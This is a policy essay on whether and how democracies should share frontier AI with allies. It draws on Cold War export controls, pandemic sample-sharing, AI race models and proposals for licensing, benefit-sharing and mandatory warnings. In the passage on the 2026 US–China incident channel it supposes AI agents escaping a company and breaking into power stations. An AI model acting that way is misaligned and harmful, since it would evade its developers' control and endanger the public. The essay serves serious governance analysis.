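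Indonesia's old bargaining position has weakened. A company often needs only a pathogen's genetic sequence and no longer has to wait for a sample. Somebody may post that sequence online, and a country can't threaten to withhold what is already public. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that at the talks in November 2026, Pakistan acknowledged the argument that manufacturers could get sequences anyway. Pakistan answered, perhaps rightly, that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely and traceable access.

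That round of talks ended on 13 November without an annex. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), the members now aim to finish by May 2027 and have planned three more rounds for January, February and March. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that the negotiators said they had made significant progress on both access and benefits. The agreement's central bargain will be settled two years after the agreement itself at the earliest.

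### CoCom and the quiet submarines

Amodei's coalition of democracies has a precedent in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its western European allies set up in 1949 to keep useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan. Members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, such as advanced computers and machine tools. Each government then licensed its own exporters, but exceptions for the most sensitive goods needed every member's consent.

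CoCom had no treaty and could not punish anyone, so it relied on each member to police its own companies. Its best-known failure began in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold a Soviet shipyard large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers precisely. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the electronic controls. The sale was worth about $17 million. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials it was exporting a simpler model. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, but the scandal became public only in 1987.

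Smoother propellers make less noise, and the US Navy relied on noise to track Soviet submarines. Estimates of what it would cost the United States to regain its advantage ran into billions of dollars. Some were as high as $30 billion, or more than $1,700 for each dollar of the sale, but the high estimates came partly from politicians who were angry with Japan. Soviet submarines had also started to get quieter before the machines arrived, and Americans spying for Moscow had revealed how easily the US Navy could follow them.

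Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years, and Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports. Before that, the exporters' governments had little reason to scrutinize exports closely. Blocking a sale would have lost their countries the business, while the military harm from allowing it fell mostly on the United States.

CoCom probably slowed the Soviet Union down. Soviet computers stayed years behind Western ones, and the Soviet government spent heavily on stealing or copying what it could not buy. But central planning would have held back the Soviet computer industry anyway, and nobody has convincingly separated the two causes. The export controls also hurt the countries that imposed them. An American expert panel estimated in 1987 that in one year they cost the US economy about $9.3 billion and reduced employment by about 188,000 jobs.

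CoCom's members closed it in 1994, after the Cold War ended. It is a good comparison for controls on chips, which, like machine tools, are physical objects that only a few companies can make and that smugglers have to carry across a border. The comparison is poor for model weights because they can be sent across a border electronically in minutes.

### What recurs, and where AI differs

Each time, something other than the needs of those left out seems to have ended the withholding.

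| What was withheld | From whom | For how long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon designs | Britain | 12 years | Britain built its own bombs, and Sputnik frightened Washington |
| Differential cryptanalysis | Everyone outside IBM and the NSA | About 16 years | Two academics found it |
| The flaw behind EternalBlue | Microsoft and its customers | Reportedly over five years | A theft |
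| Most COVID-19 vaccine doses | Poorer countries | One to two years | Rich countries had enough |
| H5N1 samples | The WHO's laboratories | About four years, with exceptions | A deal on benefits |
| Advanced machine tools | The Soviet bloc | 45 years, with leaks | The end of the Cold War |

Britain and Indonesia got better terms because they had something to offer or withhold. Low-income countries badly needed vaccines in 2021 but had little to bargain with, and they waited longest. This supports the worry that governments share technology when it suits them. It also suggests that a country without frontier AI should find out what it has that the countries with it want.

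Withholding a technology worked best against countries that could not build it themselves, but these were often not the countries the holder worried about most. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb three years after the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and three years before Britain did. Withholding also tended to harm people who had no part in the decision, such as patients in English hospitals.

Sharing also failed when the supplier could neither inspect what the recipient did with the technology nor take it back. The 1958 agreement has worked much better than the Indian reactor deal, partly because Britain already had the bomb, so the agreement created no new nuclear power. A government that wants to share AI weights with an ally can learn from the agreement's limits on passing on what was shared, but it can't assume those limits would work as well with fifteen recipients as with one.

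These cases may make withholding look worse than it usually is, because the secrets that become famous are mostly those that leaked. Histories rarely cover security flaws that an agency used quietly for years and that never hurt anyone.

People can copy AI faster than any of these earlier technologies. Britain needed almost six years to build a bomb, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. India tested its device 18 years after the United States agreed to supply the heavy water. Other governments could have used those years to notice and respond. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them, and could start the same day. But a stolen model goes out of date within months, while plutonium stays useful for thousands of years.

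Frontier models also belong to private companies. The 1946 Act made a government commission the owner of all bomb material and of every plant that could produce much of it, so Washington could decide on its own what to share. With AI, it has to work through companies that want foreign customers. The record of companies in that position is mixed. IBM kept the NSA's secret for nearly two decades, but Toshiba Machine lied to its own government to make a $17 million sale.

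Hosted access may be the biggest difference between AI and these earlier technologies, because it lets a country share what a technology can do without handing over the technology. Canada had no such option in 1956. The American bombs on British airfields were a similar arrangement, and they helped defend Britain. But Britain kept building its own bombs, and an ally that can afford to build its own models may do the same even if it has hosted access.

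## Does sharing make a race for advanced AI more or less dangerous?

An ally that builds its own frontier model becomes another competitor, and competitors in a hurry may skip safety work to finish first. Sharing could increase or reduce the pressure to hurry. Researchers study this with formal models, simplified games in which each player makes its best choice given what the others do. The percentages from these games are not forecasts, because nobody can measure most of the quantities involved. But researchers have to state their assumptions, so readers can see which one a result depends on.

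### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams racing to build the first extremely powerful AI. They define three quantities:

- Capability (*c*) is a team's skill at building AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Safety level (*s*) measures the precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
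- Enmity (*e*) measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. At enmity 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A disaster is equally bad for every team.

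The safety level that teams choose depends on what they know. With *n* teams, and with 1 as the upper limit for *s*, the results are:

- If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses *s* = µ/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

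Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 0.9, with µ at 1.5 and enmity at 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.75. A wins by 0.45 to 0.15, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses 0.6 and B chooses 0.45. A still wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 40%.

If both capabilities are public, B can see that it will lose unless it drops its precautions. It has no reason to keep them, because it considers A's success as bad as a disaster. Without precautions B scores 0.9, so A can raise its safety level only to 0.3 before B overtakes it. A wins again, with a 70% chance of disaster.

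Lower enmity makes the race much safer. At enmity 0.5, B would rather let a careful A win than gamble recklessly itself, so A can choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster in the public case falls to 40%.

Those figures are for one pair of teams. The table shows averages over all the capabilities that teams could be randomly assigned, calculated using the paper's formulas with µ = 1.5.

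| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 63% | 63% |

A race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capability, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know whether cutting corners on safety would help. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones cut corners to compensate. If they also know each other's, a close second forces the leader to hurry. More teams usually means more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. The exception is a race where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because extra teams then make it less likely that a weak, careless one wins.

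### Adding luck

In Armstrong's race the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the state with the lower score some chance of winning. That chance shrinks as the race's "decisiveness", *m*, rises. A state's probability of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is its score minus its rival's. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 65% of the time if *m* is 2 and 95% if *m* is 10.

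More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety brings a larger increase in the chance of victory. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes the riskier of the two when decisiveness (*m*) exceeds about 6. Below that level, public knowledge mainly leads states that discover they are far behind to compete less hard. Above it, states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win.

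The paper's historical examples include the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to their 40. The paper suggests that honest, credible disclosure might have prevented a dangerous build-up. That may be right, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after learning it was ahead, so fear of being behind can't have been the only cause. The paper uses Sputnik as an example of the opposite effect, in which learning of a rival's progress speeds up a race. The United States had given its satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet launch revealed a close race, and it launched its own satellite four months later.

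Two of their extensions matter for AI. In the first, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, which makes the race more dangerous because each state benefits less from its own precautions. This is closer to real AI development, where a company in second place can also lose control of a model. In the second, some states mind disasters less than others. They expect this of autocracies, citing evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. A democracy racing such a state chooses less safety than it would against another democracy.

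### When states can wait

Teams in Armstrong's race have to build something. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft marked as preliminary, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let two states wait instead. Each state has a level of knowledge about a technology, from 1 to 3, which rises by chance over time. In each period, it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is the most likely to win and the most likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. The payoff is 0 for winning, −*e* for losing, and −1 for each state if there is a disaster.

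The authors find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. They call this risk compensation, and drivers who speed up because they have better brakes are a familiar example. In one of their calculations, enmity is 0.3 and one state leads. What the states do depends on the chance of disaster each time one of them deploys the most powerful version it can:

- Above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one is behind. If the laggard catches up, both use the weaker, better-understood version.
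- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both states use their most powerful version if they draw level.
- Below about 17%, both always use their most powerful version.

Suppose a safety discovery lowers that chance from 21% to 16%. Each deployment is now safer, but both states start deploying versions they had been too frightened to use, so the race becomes more likely to end in disaster. Further improvements lower the total risk, because the states can't become any more reckless. When enmity is high, states are often willing to take the risk anyway, so a safety discovery is more likely to help. These results describe the safest equilibrium in each case, and real states might do worse.

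The other main finding of the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a race with a clear leader is safer than a close one if enmity is moderate or the laggard has little hope of winning. But the paper also describes a more dangerous case, in which enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. The laggard then gambles on a technology it doesn't understand well. If it catches up, the shared risk falls because it can compete with a version it understands better.

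This has a little experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move. People playing a game risk far less than governments do, so the result is better evidence of how people react to falling behind than of what the Chinese government would do.

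### Sharing capability with allies

Suppose the United States, as team A, shares its most advanced AI with Japan. The effect depends on whether Japan joins the American effort or starts its own. If pooling their engineers and chips raises A's capability from 1.2 to 1.4, A's lead over team B grows from 0.3 to 0.5. When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, this lowers the chance of disaster from 70% to 50%. If Japan instead becomes a third racer, the average chance of disaster in the table rises from 52% to 63%.

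The second figure is probably too pessimistic, because Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same enmity. Japan would mind an American victory much less than a Chinese one, so it would have less reason to cut corners on safety to beat the United States. When Stafford and colleagues tried their game with three states, two leaders and one laggard were safer than a single leader or a three-way tie for some intermediate values of enmity and of the laggard's chances.

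Sharing with Japan also gives China one more place to steal from. If a leak raised B's capability from 0.9 to 1.1, A's lead would shrink to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would rise to 90%. But under the conditions Stafford and colleagues describe, a capable and hostile laggard becomes more careful as it catches up. Their laggard gains understanding, including how to deploy a given version more safely, whereas a team in Armstrong's race gains only speed. A thief who copies model weights gets the model's capability without much of its maker's understanding, so Armstrong's pessimistic account seems to fit stolen weights better.

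These models also treat each state as a single player, which fits the United States badly. An American company might be months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor but only weeks ahead of another American one. The pressure to hurry comes from the nearest competitor, so widening the national lead would not relieve it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts them toward speed. Pooling between the United States and Japan would do little for safety if the companies in each country kept racing one another. A common limit on pace, like the one Amodei proposed in September, would do more for safety.

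### Sharing safety methods with everyone

In Armstrong's race, better safety methods help whoever has them. A method that halves the speed a team loses for each unit of safety has the same effect in the formulas as doubling µ. With two teams, enmity at 1 and public capabilities, it cuts the average chance of disaster from 52% to 30%. This is a good reason to give such a method to rivals, since a rival might win.

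Safety progress also makes it easier for rivals to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Both firms race if the risk is low, only restraint is stable if it is high, and either outcome can last in between. Faster safety progress makes restraint stable in more cases, but even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing remains an equilibrium for some levels of risk. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

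The main argument against sharing safety techniques is risk compensation, which qualifies Bostrom's view that openness about them is clearly good. A rival that has held back a technology out of fear may deploy it once it becomes safer. Stafford and colleagues give the example of robotic weapons that choose targets without a human's approval. Major militaries have refrained from fielding these partly because they fear mistakes, and a modest improvement in reliability might persuade them to start. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share such results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

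American and Chinese companies already release powerful general-purpose models every few months. Sharing safety methods for these models should usually lower the risk, because there is little restraint left to undermine. For example, it would be worth giving DeepSeek a method that made a model refuse to help with biological weapons. The argument for waiting to share safety methods is stronger for uses of AI that governments have so far avoided.

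### Publishing the size of the lead

The effect of announcing a lead in AI depends on the size of the lead and on how much a small lead matters. If the United States announced that it was two years ahead, China might decide it couldn't catch up and take fewer risks, but if the announced lead were two months, both sides might hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a small lead to matter little early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and a lot near the end, so they favour openness early and secrecy late. By their reasoning, announcing a small American lead in 2026 would be risky if AI is close to the point where one side can win outright, and fairly safe if it is not.

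A rival also has to believe the announcement. Khrushchev's boasts were public, but they were false, and they encouraged the Americans to build more.

In both Armstrong's model and Emery-Xu's, the players choose their safety level only once, so they can use information only to decide how hard to race. Real competitors can also watch one another and respond, so this limitation matters most for what the models show about information. In January 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Neither can pause safely without seeing what the others are doing.

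Secrecy becomes dangerous when Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other. A firm that can hide its newest capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down. In a related paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop for good but learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. If the delay is too long, there can be an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

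Faster detection does not always help, though. When firms trust each other only moderately, a firm that can see its rival's decision sooner loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. This temptation goes away once detection is fast enough.

Two rivals who can't slow down together may be safer not knowing exactly who is ahead. If they might agree to slow down, though, each needs to see the other's progress. An American announcement would let China see whether the United States had slowed down, but the United States would learn nothing about China from it.

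### Promising the loser a share

Enmity is the only factor in these models that nearly always affects the race in the same direction, and more of it never makes the race safer. Part of enmity comes from what each side expects to suffer if it loses. A believable promise to share the gains with the loser makes losing less frightening and winning less valuable, so both sides have less reason to cut corners on safety.

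Armstrong's numbers show how large the effect could be. At enmity 1, winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing. If both teams promise that the winner will give the loser a third of its gains, winning is worth 2/3 and losing 1/3. Losing is then half as good as winning, so enmity falls to 0.5. When all capabilities are public, the average chance of disaster falls from 52% to 30%. For teams A and B it falls from 70% to 40%. The calculation assumes that the gains can be divided like money and that both teams trust the promise.

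*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when the winner gains a sizeable advantage, players can race as if there were no risk of catastrophe, however large the catastrophe would be. If that is right, making it less harmful to come second may do more to discourage racing than further warnings about disaster.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, a country can influence its rival's choice, and an offer to share could be worth making even to an adversary. The paper disputes the view that promises are pointless because a rival will race whatever anyone else does. On that view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice regardless of the other's.

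The harder problem is trust, because a state that wins a decisive advantage could break its promise to share, and nobody would be strong enough to punish it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests soft commitments to share benefits as one way to make a national AI project less of a race, because hard commitments are probably technically infeasible. Fudenberg and Koh's two 2026 models don't include such promises, and in both, a firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. A deal to share profits would weaken both effects, which should make restraint easier to sustain, but the firms would still have to trust each other to keep the deal.

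In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for an agreement that a leading state and a lagging one would both want to keep. Each state can do research that might eventually produce transformative AI. The leader offers to keep sharing some of its ordinary AI discoveries, and in return the laggard stops its own research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it shares something older, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

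Cash would not work the same way. After a single large payment, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. With regular payments, the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the laggard would expect this and refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal. The deal also reduces accidents, since only the leader experiments and the laggard receives technology the leader has already tested.

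The bargain also depends on the size of the gap between leader and laggard. In one of their high-stakes examples, it holds when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader doesn't see the laggard as enough of a threat to be worth bargaining with. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, the bargain is impossible whatever the gap.

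The best American and Chinese AI models are only a few months apart, so China may be the laggard that is too close to the leader to give up. The paper's precedent for the bargain is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology. Most of those states were far from having a bomb, so they sacrificed less by giving up the option. The bargain in the model also covers only the benefits that arrive before the race ends. The leader still wins the final race and the laggard still suffers for losing it, so the model doesn't solve the problem of promises about the final prize.

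The benefits offered under the entente strategy may persuade a country such as India not to start a race of its own. But a promise of benefits can slow China down only if China would receive them too, because India's gains don't change what China expects if it loses.

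## What rules could allies adopt for sharing?

The bargains in those models last only while both sides keep them, so allies that want to share AI for years need rules about who gets what, who decides, and what happens when a member breaks its commitments. Governments and researchers have outlined four designs. The first licenses exports by country, the second offers benefits in exchange for safety duties, the third has allies test AI models and pass on warnings together, and the fourth is an agreement open to all countries.

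### Tiered licensing

The most detailed example is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies in the top tier, made up of the United States and 18 allies, could buy advanced chips almost freely. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, were in the bottom tier and could buy almost none. Every other country was in the middle tier.

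The middle tier's limit of roughly 50,000 H100s per country was looser than it sounds:

- Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence and did not count towards the limit.
- A government that signed an agreement with Washington on security could double its country's limit.
- A company that met strict security standards could buy up to about 320,000 H100s' worth over two years.
- Large cloud companies from the top tier could put up to 7% of their computing capacity in any one middle-tier country.

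The rule also required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold almost no model had passed at the time. Companies based in top-tier countries were exempt. The rule did not cover open-weight models or hosted access, so it would not have stopped a customer in Brazil from using Fable 5 over the internet.

Commerce alone decided each country's tier. It could enforce the rule by refusing licences, and deliberate violations of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Many allies disliked the list. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland and Portugal were not, although both are in NATO and goods move freely between them and Germany, which was in the top tier.

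In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The administration argued, among other things, that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by ranking them as second-tier.

By late 2026, no single scheme had replaced the rule. For chips, Commerce still writes general rules in public. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November restriction on remote access as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before addressing public comments.

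Officials have used letters to set the rules for sharing models. The letter of 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the ban on Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said the approval was for US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so it did not cover agencies in allied countries. The June executive order also mentions "other trusted partners" but does not define the term, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes.

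### A published list or a private letter?

A country can check a published list to see where it stands before it spends any money. Portugal's government could read the Diffusion Rule, see that it was in the middle tier, and start lobbying or negotiating a security agreement. A company planning a data centre there could work out how many chips it might get over three years. In June 2026, foreign customers learned of the restriction only when the models stopped working. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. At the Evian summit, President Macron told Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, that would harm both American AI companies and the economies that build on their products.

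Case-by-case approval has advantages, though. A list treats everyone in a country alike, so a careless company in Germany gets chips that a careful hospital in Portugal can't. Smugglers can also read the list and set up a front company in a top-tier country. An official who reviews each case can use secret evidence and change course within hours, but can also ask for something new each time.

Publishing a rule gives allies notice and something to argue about, though it doesn't make the rule last, as the Diffusion Rule showed. It is probably sensible to publish the criteria and keep the letters for emergencies. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) makes a similar recommendation, that the government publish a risk-based framework for vetting the foreign staff of American AI companies, partly because Commerce lifted its controls in June only for two particular models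 and could restrict the next one in the same way. A cyber-defence agency in an allied country needs such a framework at least as much, because it can't relocate to the United States and seek legal help with immigration, as an individual worker could.

### Benefits in return for safety

Under a licensing system, the exporting country decides what other countries may buy. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, proposed a bargain instead in "Chips for Peace", a 2024 Lawfare essay named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Members of the coalition would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, and acting together to stop states outside the coalition from undercutting them. The United States and a few allies control the supply of advanced chips, which they could offer to states that join and withhold from states that don't.

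The members would make the rules together, at least on paper, and a state that broke its safety duties would lose its benefits. The country that supplies most of the benefits would have the most influence over whether a state lost them.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis and co-authors distinguish three things members might receive: resources for AI, such as compute and data; access to finished systems; and a share of the money that AI companies earn. They also find several motives for sharing, including economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination and the giver's own foreign policy.

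The last two motives favor different kinds of sharing. A government that shares to win support will prefer to offer hosted access, which it can withdraw if the other country changes sides, while a country that wants to run its own affairs will prefer chips and training for its engineers, because it would keep them. Two governments with these different aims could sign the same agreement and quarrel over it a year later.

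American policy in 2026 offers some of the benefits of O'Keefe's bargain without the safety duties. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, under the American AI Export Program, partner countries' leading AI companies would build on American technology, several lenders would provide finance, and a new tech corps inside the Peace Corps would help public services use AI. Recipients mainly contribute by buying American technology. This is easier to negotiate than O'Keefe's bargain, but it does little to stop a buyer from developing something dangerous.

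O'Keefe's bargain also depends on how much countries want what the coalition has. In November, a UN scientific panel advised governments that they could adapt open-weight models or build narrower systems for particular tasks, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports. A country satisfied with those options has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for a frontier model. If the coalition pays countries to give up dangerous AI projects, it also gives other countries a reason to start one.

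### Why should the recipient believe it?

Suppose a country would have to give up an AI programme worth 10 points in return for access to an ally's AI worth 4 points a year for five years. (The numbers are invented.) If the ally is sure to keep its promise, the deal is worth 20 points and the country should accept. If there is instead a 40% chance at the start of each year after the first that the ally ends the access for good, the deal is worth 4 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + 0.6⁴), or about 9.2 points, and the country should refuse. At a 20% chance, the deal is worth about 13.4 points and the country should accept.

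Nobody knows how likely a future American president is to stop sharing, but the chance is clearly not zero. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months. Partner governments can't do much about American elections, so they would need arrangements that give the next president a reason to keep sharing or make it difficult to stop.

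A contract alone may not protect an ally's access. If Washington forbids Anthropic to serve a Danish hospital, the company can say that the law prevents it from performing its contract. The promise has to come from the government, backed by money that a tribunal outside the United States can award. The United States has accepted a similar arrangement as a claimant. To end the hostage crisis in 1981, Iran put money into a special account abroad to pay American claims upheld by a tribunal in The Hague, and promised to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. An AI coalition could require a country that shares AI to keep such an account for users it wrongly cuts off. Money won't restart a hospital's defences, but the risk of having to pay would make officials consider the cost before cutting off service.

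Compute placed abroad gives a recipient more protection. If the coalition installs Danish-owned chips in Denmark, the Danes would lose the best American models after a quarrel with Washington, but they could keep running their own models or open ones. The chips would become outdated within several years. The protection is much weaker if an American company owns the data centre and can lock customers out remotely.

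Escrow means giving something valuable to a third party, who releases it when agreed conditions are met. Software companies already deposit source code in this way, so that customers can maintain a product if its maker goes bankrupt. A developer could place an encrypted copy of a model's weights in a Swiss vault and divide the key among three governments, which would release it only if a panel found that the side sharing the model had broken the agreement. For a dangerous model, this carries the same risk of theft as a guarded copy held by an ally, and the copy would soon be outdated. Escrow works better for money, as in the 1981 settlement between the United States and Iran, which exchanged Iran's frozen assets for American hostages. The United States moved nearly $8 billion into an account at the Bank of England, and Algeria, the go-between, released the money once the hostages had left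 Iran.

The giver could also deliver some of the benefits in advance. In the invented example, suppose it delivers 10 points' worth of chips at the signing and access worth 2 points a year after that. Even with a 40% chance of a cut-off each year, the deal is worth about 14.6 points, so the country should now accept. But this moves the risk to the giver, because the recipient could take the chips and carry on with its programme, as in Stafford and Trager's case of a single payment. Delivering a batch of chips after each inspection would divide the risk between the two sides.

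A recipient that pays first takes on the risk that the supplier won't deliver. Pakistan paid about $658 million for 28 American fighter jets whose delivery the United States blocked in 1990, because the president could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. The two governments settled eight years later, with part of the compensation in wheat. A coalition's safety duties would often give a supplier a similar legal reason to withhold AI, so recipients should insist that someone other than the supplier decides whether they have broken the rules.

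### Shared testing and shared warnings

Allies can also share what they know about a model without sharing the model. Britain, the United States and eight other members, including Japan, Kenya and the EU, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. In an early joint exercise, the British, American and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, which they could download without permission. For a closed model, the institutes need the developer's consent, and Britain's reported difficulties this year suggest they may also need the US government's.

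Canada and Britain agreed to cooperate on AI safety in May 2024, and the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* linked that agreement to the growing network. They renewed it in October 2026. Under the new text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026) carried, the two governments will:

- work on security standards that each can recognise
- exchange what they learn about frontier models and ways of testing them
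- explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations
- share more information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting"

Sharing the most serious warnings through the Five Eyes helps Canada and Britain but may leave out other allies. The Five Eyes have exchanged secrets for decades, so their officials already have secure lines and contacts. But these warnings would reach fewer governments than less serious ones, and Norway or Germany would receive them only with the sender's permission.

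A wider group made a looser promise in the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. Six states (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) signed it with ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that the signatories also plan a public collection of test results in a standard format so that people can compare models. The collection would leave out sensitive information, presumably including the results a cyber-defence agency would most want.

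The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists none of the three governments as signatories. Japan's prime minister said afterwards that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

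He is probably right about companies under commercial pressure. A company that finds its own model misbehaving the week before a launch has a strong reason to call the problem minor. The Paris signatories might still keep their promises when a warning would do them little harm. A shared format for test results would also be useful, even if some companies left parts of it blank.

After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, Washington announced that the United States and China would also set up a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971. They promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, because each feared that the other would mistake an accident for an attack. A swarm of AI agents that escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese power stations could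 cause the same confusion. But that fear gives neither government a reason to report a software flaw that it could secretly use against the other. An incident channel may prevent a war, but it is therefore a poor substitute for a rule on warnings.

### A duty to warn

All these arrangements let governments pass on warnings, but hardly any require it. Rules in other fields do require warnings. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges states to notify any country that a nuclear accident might affect. Under the International Health Regulations, a state has 24 hours after assessing an event to tell the WHO that it might become an international emergency. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product.

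Allies that share AI could base a duty on these laws. The draft below covers both dangers from AI systems and dangers that people discover using AI.

| Element | Draft rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer or agency has good evidence of a danger that could seriously harm people in another member state. The clock starts when the finder first tells anyone outside its own team. | If the clock started at "confirmation", an agency could stop it by never confirming anything |
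| Deadline | 24 hours if an attack is under way or AI agents are out of control; otherwise seven days to tell whoever can write the repair and 30 days to tell other defenders | An active attack leaves no time for a committee, but a flaw that nobody is using does |
| Recipients | The maker of the product first, then every member's cyber-defence agency at the same hour. Non-members hear when the repair comes out, or at once if they are under attack. | Members can't use early warnings as favours if everyone gets them together |
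| Permitted delay | 90 days, which the holder can renew by giving written reasons. If the repair will take years, the holder must publish a warning without the method. | Google's security researchers already give most manufacturers 90 days |
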